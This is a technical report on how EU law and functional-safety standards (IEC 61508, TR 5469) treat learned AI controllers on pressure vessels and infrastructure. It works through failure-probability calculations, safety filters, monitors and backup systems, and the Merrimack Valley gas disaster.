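The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An AI system that manages pressure can be high-risk as a safety component, either of a product that certain EU laws cover or in the running of certain infrastructure.

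In July 2026, the European Union clarified that a "safety component" is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. An AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

**Pressure equipment.** Under the European Commission's draft, an AI is a safety component if it is intended to predict runaway pressure and trigger protective measures such as a shutdown. It is high-risk only if the equipment it protects is also of a type that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers can generally check simple, low-risk products themselves, and AI in those products is not high-risk. An add-on or software update supplied after the vessel can also qualify. The Act does not extend the EU's product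 laws to new kinds of equipment, so AI protecting a pipe or wellhead that the pressure equipment law excludes would not be high-risk by this route.

A learned controller that holds the example vessel at 80 bar is harder to classify. The owner could argue that the shutdown and relief valve prevent a bad command from endangering anyone. A regulator could reply that every extra demand on the shutdown raises the chance of an accident, because shutdowns sometimes fail. The regulator's argument fits the European Commission's description of endangerment as an increase in hazard. However, the Commission also requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, which favours the owner.

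The draft's closest example is an AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. That AI counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, the controller's classification would depend on how well the vessel's other layers of protection are designed.

The infrastructure route covers safety components in the management and operation of gas, water, heating and electricity supply. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, AI falls under this route in the Commission's draft only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

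The table gives examples from the Commission's drafts, with the law firm's classification of the infrastructure cases where the Commission's own is unclear.

| AI system | Route | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | Product (pressure equipment) | Yes, if the equipment needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | Product (equipment for explosive atmospheres) | Yes, if the equipment needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
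| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Flags anomalies in power-grid data to support decisions on critical functions, including shutdown | Infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | Infrastructure | No | Not applicable |
| Warns a power-grid control centre of a likely outage | Infrastructure | No | Not applicable |

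The two power-grid examples are hard to tell apart because both systems find a problem and leave the decision to a person. The European Commission exempts the outage-warning system because it is one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. The Commission adds, correctly, that a false warning would not cause an outage, but a missed warning could matter a great deal once operators rely on the system.

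The Commission may also have to revise its narrow reading of the infrastructure route. The draft would probably exclude a learned controller at a gas pressure-regulating station because its job is ordinary operation. Under the July amendment, however, an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component even if its purpose is optimisation. The Merrimack Valley fires began with a failure of ordinary pressure control, which is a good argument for including such a controller.

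### Deadlines and older systems

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

Some details could still change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will relax the AI Act's duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. For machinery, such as compressors, the Commission must now instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI that protects a compressor and another that protects the vessel next to it could therefore fall under different laws, although the legislators intend the level of protection to be consistent.

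Systems already in use or on sale before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. A pressure controller could therefore stay on the market for years after 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

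This exemption suits conventional equipment better than learned systems. Retraining can change how a controller behaves without changing its software or hardware, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change in design. The plant at Yokkaichi, for example, replaced its controller with a more stable version within months of the first trial. If a European plant did the same after the deadline, its owner and the regulator might disagree about whether the exemption still applied.

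### Conflicts and gaps between the regimes

The regimes differ most on AI that only advises. Havtil covers AI used for planning and decision support because it can affect safety directly or indirectly, and HSE covers any use that affects health and safety at work. Under the European Commission's draft, the high-risk duties would not apply to many such systems, although other safety laws would still apply to the plant. A company that installed the same advisory model in Norway and in an EU country might have to document its training data for the regulator only in Norway.

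The AI Act's infrastructure route also leaves out much of the industry, because it covers gas supply but not oil production, chemical manufacturing or carbon dioxide storage. AI in a chemical plant may still be high-risk as part of a product, such as a pressure vessel. The product route is less suited to a model that sets injection rates at a carbon dioxide storage site, where the main danger may be a fault slipping deep underground rather than a manufactured product failing.

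None of these texts bans a learned model from the final safety function. Havtil would allow one that met the existing requirements for barriers, and the AI Act would allow one that met the high-risk duties. CISA warns that AI may fall short of the safety certification that critical plants need, but it objects most strongly to language models. A company replacing the 100-bar rule with a trained model would have to show how often the model might fail to close the inlet. The laws leave how to show this largely to technical standards, and CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems rather than industrial plants.

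## How functional safety standards measure predictability

Companies and regulators mostly rely on two technical standards to decide whether an automatic shutdown is reliable enough. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508) in 1998 and revised it in 2010. It covers all industries, and manufacturers use it to develop and certify equipment such as safety controllers. IEC 61511 adapts it for plant owners and engineering companies in the process industry, who mostly build their systems from certified parts.

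Both standards divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, so engineers can give its failures a probability. Systematic failures come from faults in the specification, design, program or procedures, including a wrongly trained model. The standards try to prevent these faults by controlling how people specify, build and check the system.

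### Random failures and safety integrity levels

The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more reliable it must be. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the standards limit the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of PFD.

| SIL | PFD | Fails at most about once in |
|---|---|---|
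| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |

Functions needed more often have a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

On the example vessel, the function that closes the inlet at 100 bar consists of a sensor, some logic and a valve. The valve stands open every day, so if it sticks open, nobody will notice until a test or a real emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. For a single component, the average PFD is approximately

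PFD = (λ × τ) / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the component has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily to about λ × τ just before the next test, so the average is half of that.

Suppose the inlet valve has 5 × 10^-7 such failures per hour and staff test it once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its PFD is 5 × 10^-7 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0022, which is within SIL 2. The valve would fail to close about once in 460 demands. The SIL applies to the whole function, though, so engineers add the PFDs of the sensor and the logic to the valve's. If these were 0.001 and 0.0001, the total would be 0.0033, still within SIL 2.

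Testing the valve every five months would bring its own PFD down to about 0.0009, which is in the SIL 3 range. As Lundteigen points out, more frequent testing only shortens the time a failure can stay hidden and doesn't make equipment more reliable. This number alone would not qualify the function for SIL 3, because the standards also set requirements for backup hardware and for avoiding systematic faults, which get stricter as the SIL rises.

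The formula assumes that a component works at first, fails at some random moment, and works again after a test reveals the failure and someone repairs it. A wrongly trained model, however, is faulty from the first day. Suppose the company replaces the 100-bar rule with a neural network that misses one real demand in 20 because its training records included no cold days. If staff always run the yearly test in mild weather, the network passes every time.

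The computer running the network may be very reliable, and the hardware calculation would still give 0.0033. But the function would fail on about 5% of demands, which is only SIL 1. Monthly tests in mild weather would reduce the 0.0033 but not the 5%, and a second computer running the same network would miss the same demands. The formula cannot supply the 5%, but the company could try to estimate it by giving the network a large number of realistic demands.

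### How the standards deal with systematic faults

Conventional software has systematic faults too. If a programmer types 1,000 instead of 100 for a shutdown setting, the shutdown will never act in time, however good the hardware is. IEC 61508 addresses such mistakes through the development process and does not require an estimate of their probability. Part 3, which covers software, lists techniques for each stage of development and rates each one for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

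The *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), an assessors' guide from the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists the evidence a company needs. The company must plan its validation tests in advance, including the input signals, expected outputs and pass criteria. The software's developers must not carry out the tests. The tests must cover every requirement and every mode of operation, including start-up, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. An independent person must review the plan at SIL 1, an independent department at SIL 2 and an independent organisation at SIL 3 or 4.

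This gives a regulator indirect predictability. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't measure the probability that the software is wrong. The method works best when the software is small enough for people to check thoroughly, and the guide tells assessors to look for a design that keeps the safety-related part as small and simple as practicable.

A company can also justify reusing existing software by its record, an argument called "proven in use". The 61508 Association expects a full fault history, similar conditions of use and auditable figures for the number of copies in service. If the record combines several versions, the company needs a quantitative reason for treating them as one.

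The learned controller at Yokkaichi would have trouble meeting these conditions. Four years on one distillation column is about 35,000 hours, and it is unclear from the public accounts how long the current version has been running. For hardware, Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million hours across at least ten applications. The plant doesn't need such evidence for ordinary control, but a supplier would need it to use the Yokkaichi record in support of a safety function.

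### What a learned model disturbs

Most of this evidence depends on a written description of what the software should do and how. TR 5469, a technical report that the standards bodies ISO and IEC released in January 2024, describes what changes when the software learns from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Lundteigen gives the example of a written requirement that software shall trip a reactor on high pressure. Engineers refine it until it specifies a particular pressure transmitter, input channel and valve. A company training a neural network can still write the first requirement, but training data and a scoring formula replace the detailed statements. If the network must close the inlet on cold days, the developers have to supply suitable examples and then check whether it learned from them.

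**Traceability.** In conventional software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirement. A neural network uses the same internal numbers to respond to every hazard, so retraining it on cold-day records to correct the missed closures may also change how it responds on warm days. TR 5469 notes that developers therefore cannot test the protection against each hazard separately, as they usually can with conventional software.

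**Known failure modes.** Engineers can list the ways a valve or sensor might fail and design a test or diagnostic for each. Safety software also checks itself for problems such as corrupted memory or steps that run in the wrong order. A wrongly trained network can pass all these checks because the computer is running it correctly. TR 5469 suggests looking for possible faults in the training data, the model and the learning process. This can uncover causes such as mislabelled records, but it may not show the pressures and temperatures at which the network gives wrong answers.

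**Control of changes.** When a company changes conventional safety software, it works out which modules the change affects and rechecks them. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so it is hard to argue that any part of its behaviour is unaffected. According to TR 5469, the usual change procedures still apply, and a company should plan in advance which events would lead to a change and what it would then do. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), extends version control to data, development tools and third-party code. Without such records, an investigator might be unable to reconstruct how the version running on the day of an accident was made.

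### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The one entry in IEC 61508 that mentions AI by name is narrower than the standard's reputation for banning AI suggests. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes the standard as practically forbidding it in many critical infrastructures.

The entry is listed as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques in the standard's software part. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the technique is "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and that the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is a strong warning, but Lundteigen explains that a company can still use such a technique if it justifies doing so.

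The entry also concerns a particular use of AI, which IEC (2000) describes in the seventh part of the first edition. In that description, AI-based systems would help forecast faults from trends, correct faults, and support maintenance and supervision. Their rules might come directly from the specification, so people could check them against it. The description's two references date from the 1980s, and one is a textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules written by people. Analog Devices quotes part of the same description from the 2010 edition.

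Read literally, the entry covers a program that helps a safety system cope with its own faults, but it doesn't clearly cover a neural network that decides when to close an inlet valve. A company would gain little from this reading, because the rest of the standard still applies to the network. Lundteigen's argument rests mainly on another table, which lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All of these are difficult to show for a trained model.

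The third edition will deal with AI more directly, by sorting software into three classes taken from TR 5469. BSI, Britain's national standards body, released a draft of the first part for comment. The draft applies to class I software as it stands, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope mentions class III software only in a note that SILs can apply to the hardware running software of any class. A buyer could easily misread a certificate for such hardware, since a SIL 3 computer can run a neural network that has no SIL.

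This edition is close to publication. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026 and listed 24 August for the final draft. The published wording may differ from the draft that BSI circulated.

### TR 5469 and its planned successor

In TR 5469, software belongs to class I if developers can build and review it using existing safety standards. A simple formula with numbers an engineer set by hand would usually qualify. For class II software, existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but other methods can cover the rest. For class III software, no known methods are sufficient. Deep neural networks are likely to be in class II or III. If people could fully explain how a network behaves, it could in theory move to class I.

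TR 5469 also grades AI by how it is used. The right-hand column applies its definitions to the example vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in the safety system | Decides when to close the inlet |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making those decisions | Checks the shutdown's pressure sensor for drift |
| B1 and B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | Drafts code for the 100-bar rule |
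| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Controls the outlet valve |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Forecasts energy use from a one-way data feed |

Level C matters most for the learned controllers already in use. The controller on the outlet valve has no part in the shutdown, but it can change how often the shutdown is needed. If demands rose from one a year to 20, an inlet valve with a PFD of 0.0022 would fail to close when needed about once every 23 years instead of once every 460. The shutdown itself would be no less reliable, but the PFD table would no longer apply because demands would be too frequent.

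TR 5469's advice is therefore demanding for ordinary control as well. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for class III software at any level from A1 to C and accepts such software only at level D. It also recommends that models at levels A to C stop learning before they go into use. A company that controls its outlet valve with an opaque network would have to show either that the network belongs in class II or that the valve cannot affect the safety function. The second would be difficult to show if a bad command could raise the pressure.

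For class II software, much of the advice is about data. Developers should check that the test data include every hazard in the hazard analysis. On the vessel, these might include a stuck outlet valve and a surge in the inflow. The data should be large and diverse enough to cover reasonable variations of each hazard, such as different temperatures. The network's decision should also stay the same when an input changes in an irrelevant way. TR 5469 acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, and also recommends monitors and limits around the model.

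Nobody has to follow this advice, because a technical report contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other organisations treat such documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice. Ladkin also doubts that TR 5469 fits adaptive control, in which a network helps to steer equipment and may keep learning as it does so. In Ladkin's reading, the report describes AI as a store of knowledge that conventional software consults to produce a prediction, while an adaptive controller sends commands to equipment. The objection is not decisive, since Ladkin accepts that a prediction is only the report's example of an output, but it is a fair warning to anyone applying the report to a controller like the one at Yokkaichi.

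TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice into requirements, but it was unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April. In July, Lundteigen said TR 5469 was still being developed into a formal standard. Until the requirements are final, a company's assessor has to decide what evidence is enough for a class II model.

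### The case for keeping learned software out

Lundteigen argues that a safety function must perform as specified every time it is needed, because unexpected behaviour can confuse people and make a dangerous situation worse. IEC 61508 restricts design choices so that the system is simple enough to verify fully. A trained model is hard to verify in that way, and it may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines over time.

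An Analog Devices engineer quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's advice to make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies. The engineer also objects that AI is non-deterministic, although this is less true of a network whose parameters are fixed. KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that deep-learning systems are too complex to describe in full, which makes them difficult to evaluate. Ladkin adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings cannot be analysed, and that evaluating safety software statistically instead is controversial.

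The case for exclusion is very strong for the example vessel, because a sensor can measure the danger directly and one line of logic is enough to respond to it. A network that replaced the 100-bar rule would bring all the problems of specification and checking, and at best it would close the valve at the same pressure.

### The reply that the standards were written for other software

Defenders of learned software answer that IEC 61508 assumes people specify a program and then write it, so a trained model can fail to fit that process without being dangerous. The IET takes a moderate version of this view. It says "alternative safety arguments" will have to fill the gap between AI methods and conventional good practice, but it still expects companies to justify any use of AI against the principles of the existing standards. It recommends caution where there is uncertainty and the consequences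 could be severe.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* argues that conservative standards hold back AI that could make energy production more sustainable, for example by cutting the carbon emissions of coal-fired power plants. Cutting emissions sounds like a task for ordinary control, where a company can often keep a conventional shutdown system separate from the AI, as the plant at Yokkaichi does. The example therefore gives little reason to relax the rules for the shutdown system itself.

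The history of programmable controllers better supports the reply. Many engineers once distrusted these controllers, and IEC 61508 came out of the effort to find safe ways of using them. Lundteigen credits them with better fault diagnosis and with safety logic for plants too complex for hardwired relays, benefits the industry would have missed if it had kept to relays. But the controllers became acceptable as engineers developed ways to specify and check their programs, and TR 5469 states that adequate methods do not yet exist for class III software.

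The reply is most convincing where no single measurement reveals the danger. Gas entering a well, for example, may first show up as a slight pattern across several readings, which a fixed rule could miss. A company could let a learned detector start a shutdown but not delay or block one, as with the extra trigger that Markussen and colleagues suggest for push-button shutdowns. If the company also left the detector out of the PFD calculation, the conventional function would have to meet its SIL alone.

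## Limits, monitors and backup systems around an AI controller

TR 5469 identifies no adequate way to assure the most opaque models, yet companies already let learned controllers operate valves. One response, often called bounded autonomy, is to accept that the model is opaque and restrict what it can do. Conventional equipment enforces limits, the AI chooses freely within them, and the regulator examines mainly the equipment.

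The use of monitors and backup systems is older than today's learned controllers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that a safety monitor limits how many parts of a system need a high level of trust, and that such monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes several variants of Simplex, a well-known design introduced by Sha. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, thoroughly checked one that takes over if the complex one is about to make the system unsafe.

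Learned controllers need outside limits because training only discourages bad behaviour. A developer could deduct 1,000 points from the reward each time the example vessel exceeds 98 bar, but the controller might still let that happen in a situation that never came up in training. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a controller will stay within a plant's limits. Most methods that add limits satisfy them only on average, whereas process plants typically need them to hold at every step.

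### From the AI's output to the valve

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the published edition of TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Myklebust and colleagues adapt its architecture into a single diagram. They place the architecture inside a safety function, but it could also sit between a learned controller and the vessel's outlet valve.

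The chain starts with the AI's output, here a valve setting. If the company runs three models and they propose 30%, 52% and 54% open, a voting step can take the middle value, 52%, so the 30% outlier isn't used. Voting works well against isolated errors, but not against a gap in training records that all three models share.

If the chosen setting breaks a limit, limiting logic then changes it. The diagram marks this step "if possible", and it may not be possible for some processes because the safe range changes with conditions.

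A supervisor compares the outputs with a safe range. It can tighten the limits or operate a switch that disconnects the AI and gives control of the valve to a backup. The backup is deliberately basic, and one slide describes its job as "Action to achieve safe state, not much more". On the vessel, the backup could be a conventional controller that holds 80 bar or a rule that opens the outlet fully. A person can also be the backup if there is enough time to take over.

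Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, use an extended version with two more checks. An input guard verifies that incoming data have the right format and plausible values, and a monitor flags inputs unlike the training data. If the training data go no lower than −5°C and today's temperature is −15°C, the monitor can warn the operator before the AI proposes anything wrong, whereas a supervisor that checks only outputs can't react until the AI has produced a bad one.

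The company now needs strong evidence about the limiting logic, the supervisor, the switch and the backup, which is much easier to produce if all four are simple. Myklebust and colleagues allow the supervisor to be an AI, but a regulator would then have to ask how anyone can predict what it will do. The switch also needs regular testing because, like the inlet valve, it can fail without anyone noticing.

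### A safety filter on the example vessel

A safety filter is a more flexible form of limiting logic. It checks a proposed action regardless of which controller produced it, and modifies the action only if safety requires it (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*).

For the example vessel, the company might set a ceiling of 98 bar, just below the shutdown at 100. Once a minute, the filter applies this rule:

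allowed rise over the next minute = 0.1 × (98 − measured pressure)

At 88 bar, the pressure is 10 bar below the 98 bar ceiling, so the rule allows it to rise by 0.1 × 10, or 1 bar, in the next minute. If the AI outputs a valve setting that would raise the pressure by 3 bar a minute, the filter opens the valve further to limit the rise to 1 bar. A minute later the pressure is 89 bar and the allowance is 0.9 bar. The gap to the ceiling can shrink by at most a tenth each minute, from 10 bar to 9 and then 8.1. Whatever settings the AI outputs, the pressure is at most 94.5 bar after ten minutes and 97.6 bar after half an hour, and it never reaches 98 bar.

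Schoellig and colleagues give the general form of the rule. If *b* is the distance to the limit, the filter requires

*b*(next) − *b*(now) ≥ −α(*b*(now))

where α sets how much of the distance the system may use up in one step. On the vessel, α(*b*) is 0.1*b*. With 0.5*b* instead, the filter would allow 5 bar a minute at 88 bar and the AI's request for 3 would pass unchanged. The AI would have more freedom, but there would be less time to correct an error.

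The filter also needs a model of the vessel to work out which valve setting produces a given rise in pressure. In this example, the inflow would raise the pressure by 6 bar a minute with the outlet shut, and each 10% of valve opening reduces that by 1 bar a minute. The AI's setting of 30% would give a rise of 3 bar a minute, and the filter changes it to 50%, which gives a rise of 1 bar a minute.

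If the inflow now surges to 8 bar a minute but the filter's model stays the same, the pressure rises by 3 bar in the first minute with the valve 50% open. The filter opens the valve slightly further each time, but every rise is 2 bar more than it calculated. The pressure passes 98 bar in the fourth minute and trips the shutdown in the fifth.

Schoellig and colleagues describe robust filters, which allow for such errors by building the uncertainty into the rule. On the vessel, a robust filter might always assume an inflow of 8 bar a minute and open the valve to 70% at 88 bar. On a normal day, the pressure would then fall by 1 bar a minute when it could safely have risen, so the company would lose some of the savings it bought the AI for.

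### Errors in the pressure reading

A wrong sensor reading is harder to deal with because the filter relies on that reading alone. The table compares the allowed rise per minute when the sensor is accurate and when it reads 5 bar low.

| True pressure (bar) | Allowed rise, accurate sensor (bar) | Allowed rise, sensor 5 bar low (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 93 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.5 |
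| 101 | −0.3 (must fall) | 0.2 |
| 103 | −0.5 (must fall) | 0 |

With the faulty sensor, the filter can let the true pressure approach 103 bar. If the shutdown uses the same sensor, it won't act, because the reading stays below 98 bar and it trips at 100. Only the relief valve at 110 bar remains. If the shutdown has its own accurate sensor, it trips when the true pressure reaches 100 bar. If the true pressure starts at 93 bar and rises as fast as the filter allows, that takes about 12 minutes.

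The shutdown must therefore have a separate sensor, and the two sensors should have as little in common as possible. If they connect to the vessel through the same small pipe, one blockage can affect both. A technician who calibrates both with the same faulty gauge can make both read low.

Filters can also leave a margin for measurement error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines a safe zone for a system's estimated state so that the true state is safe whenever the estimate is inside the zone. If the vessel's sensor is never off by more than 5 bar, capping the reading at 93 bar keeps the true pressure at or below 98 bar.

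*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a filter of this general type keeps its guarantee under small measurement errors, but also finds that setting its safety terms too high makes the commands swing sharply when the reading changes slightly. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that the filters with the strongest guarantees may be impossible to construct when errors are large. In that case, another type of filter guarantees only that the system stays within a larger zone than its designers wanted.

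Flehmig and colleagues let an AI use the same gas sensors as the emergency shutdown, but their AI only advises operators. When a ship is taking on compressed hydrogen, the AI estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of gas readings and forecasts where the hydrogen will spread, so that operators can act before the shutdown trips. Although the sensors can be shared, Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D in TR 5469 because it cannot affect the shutdown.

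That classification is reasonable, but it doesn't make the forecast an independent safeguard. If the sensors read low, the warning and the shutdown will both come late. In tests on data from a 5.8-metre channel, the forecasts were also off by an average of about 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen. That error is large compared with the 4% concentration at which hydrogen becomes flammable and the shutdown acts, though the test data included concentrations of up to 31%.

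### Misleading signals in the Merrimack Valley

The 2018 Merrimack Valley disaster shows that conventional equipment can fail to hold a limit even when it is simple and well understood. At one station, the main regulator and its backup both opened fully because they relied on the same misleading pressure signal.

NTSB had the regulators tested afterwards and found no fault in them. The station also met the federal rules and the industry's guidelines on overpressure. Under those guidelines, companies were supposed to make sure that damage to one signal pipe could not disable both regulators. No signal pipe was damaged, but the pipes for both regulators were still connected to the old main that the crew had cut off from the network. NTSB calls this a common mode failure, in which a single event defeats both the main device and its backup.

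The parent company, NiSource, had warned in a 2015 notice that a pressure regulator would open further if its signal pipe were broken or cut off, possibly with catastrophic results. But the precautions in the notice applied only to digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. The NTSB had also investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of main that supplied the pressure signal. Gas at excessive pressure reached more than 750 customers' pipes, although nobody died or suffered a major injury.

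A safety filter connected to the same signal pipes would have made no difference. If the example vessel's reading falsely fell to zero, an error too large for any reasonable safety margin to cover, the filter would allow pressure to rise by 0.1 × 98, or 9.8 bar a minute. The AI, the filter and any backup using that reading would all respond to a loss of pressure that was not happening.

Sensors elsewhere in the network did set off high-pressure alarms in the Ohio control room, and the work crew saw the gauge on the new main rise above the expected reading, but neither the alarms nor the gauge had any effect on the regulators. An automatic supervisor could have compared the regulators' signal with the pressure in the new main, but it would have been useful only if it could also shut off the supply.

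The NTSB recommended that federal rules require overpressure protection that no single operator error or equipment failure can defeat. It also listed measures that could have reduced the risk during the work, including relief valves, temporary slam-shut valves, and staff stationed at critical points to close valves by hand. A regulator assessing an AI controller could apply the same test by asking whether any single event could both mislead the AI and disable its limits at the same time.

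### Filters based on prediction

The example filter's one-minute lookahead is too short if the backup works slowly. Suppose the backup opens the vessel's outlet fully but takes two minutes to have any effect, and the pressure keeps rising at its current rate until then. Starting from 95 bar, the pressure peaks at 97 bar if it is rising by 1 bar a minute, but reaches 101 if it is rising by 3. The vessel starts below its ceiling in both cases, but in the second the backup can no longer keep it there.

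*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set as every state from which the backup can reach safety without breaking a limit on the way. The example vessel is in this set if its pressure in bar plus twice its rise in bar per minute is no more than 98. A supervisor that switches to the backup at a fixed 95 bar would switch too late if the pressure were rising by more than 1.5 bar per minute.

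A predictive filter called model predictive shielding checks this before each command. It simulates the AI acting for one more interval and the backup then taking over. If the vessel is at 88 bar and the AI's command would raise the pressure by 3 bar a minute, it would be 91 at the handover and peak at 97, so the filter allows the command. From 90 bar, the same command would lead to a peak of 99, so the filter rejects it and starts the backup at once, which would limit the peak to 96.

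This filter can be too cautious because it assumes that the backup takes over, when the AI might have opened the outlet itself a minute later. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of unnecessary interventions. They compare the filter with gatekeeper, a method that simulates the AI acting for longer periods before the backup takes over and leaves the AI in control if any of these simulations ends safely. Gatekeeper intervenes less often, but it relies on a longer forecast, which an unexpected surge in inflow could make wrong.

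Predictive filters are also harder to review. According to Schoellig and colleagues, some must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step if the plant is nonlinear, meaning that its response is not proportional to the command. The designers must decide what the plant should do if the computer finds no solution in time. A regulator might reasonably prefer a one-line rule, even if it wastes some energy, because few people can check a predictive filter.

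### Handover at a bad moment

Switching from the AI to a conventional controller can disturb the plant even when the switch happens in time. Many conventional controllers keep a running total of past errors and use it to adjust the valve. If that total keeps growing while the AI controls the valve, the valve may jump when the conventional controller takes over. Engineers can prevent this by having the idle controller track the valve's actual position.

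They also have to decide when the AI gets control back. In the Darmstadt heating network, the rule-based controller kept control until the tank's temperature returned to its permitted range. If the AI then repeats whatever caused the problem, control can pass back and forth between the two. On the example vessel, the backup might take over at 92 bar and keep control until the pressure falls below 85 bar and someone has found the cause.

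A company can avoid some handovers by not switching on a doubtful controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three outcomes: use the learned controller, reject it, or abstain because the evidence is unclear. If the outcome is to abstain, the plant stays on conventional control.

In simulations of a paper mill and a standard benchmark chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that the test approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. A controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the simulated conditions. Because the test approved some unsafe controllers, a plant that used it would still need its filter and shutdown.

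### Why an independent shutdown does not make the AI irrelevant

A company might argue that its AI needs little scrutiny because the vessel has an independent shutdown. But like any level C system in TR 5469, the AI can change how often the vessel needs that shutdown. If every failed shutdown leads to an accident,

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and a demand rate of 0.1 a year, the accident frequency is 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. If a new AI controller raises the demand rate to 0.5 a year, the accident frequency rises to 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

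If the relief valve also fails once in 100 times, independently of the shutdown, it lowers the two frequencies to 0.00001 and 0.00005 a year, but the second is still five times the first. To return to the original risk, the company would have to reduce demands to their original rate or make its protection fail one-fifth as often.

An AI could easily raise demands without making any obvious mistake. If it saves energy by running the vessel at 90 bar instead of the 80 that operators used to hold, a fault that raises the pressure by 2 bar a minute will trip the shutdown in five minutes instead of ten, leaving operators half as long to fix the problem. A good controller could also reduce demands, and halving them to 0.05 a year would halve the accident frequency.

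It is difficult to tell from a short trial which of these has happened. If demands occur at random at an average of 0.5 a year, the chance of seeing none in a year is *e*^−0.5, or about 61%. A quiet first year is therefore quite likely even if the AI has made demands five times as frequent. The company would need about six years without a demand before that rate became implausible, because the chance of seeing none in six years at that rate is about 5%.

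The company can learn faster by counting more frequent events, such as 90-bar alarms and corrections by the safety filter. If the filter corrects the AI every hour, normal operation depends on it, and any fault in the filter is much more likely to matter. A limit on either count could serve as the kind of threshold CISA recommends for returning to conventional control.

### Hazards with no simple safe state

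These protections all assume that the backup can bring the plant to a safe state. The filters that Kim and colleagues review require a set of conditions that the backup can maintain indefinitely. For the example vessel, these could be a closed inlet and a steady pressure. Wells and storage reservoirs may have no equivalent that the backup can reach quickly.

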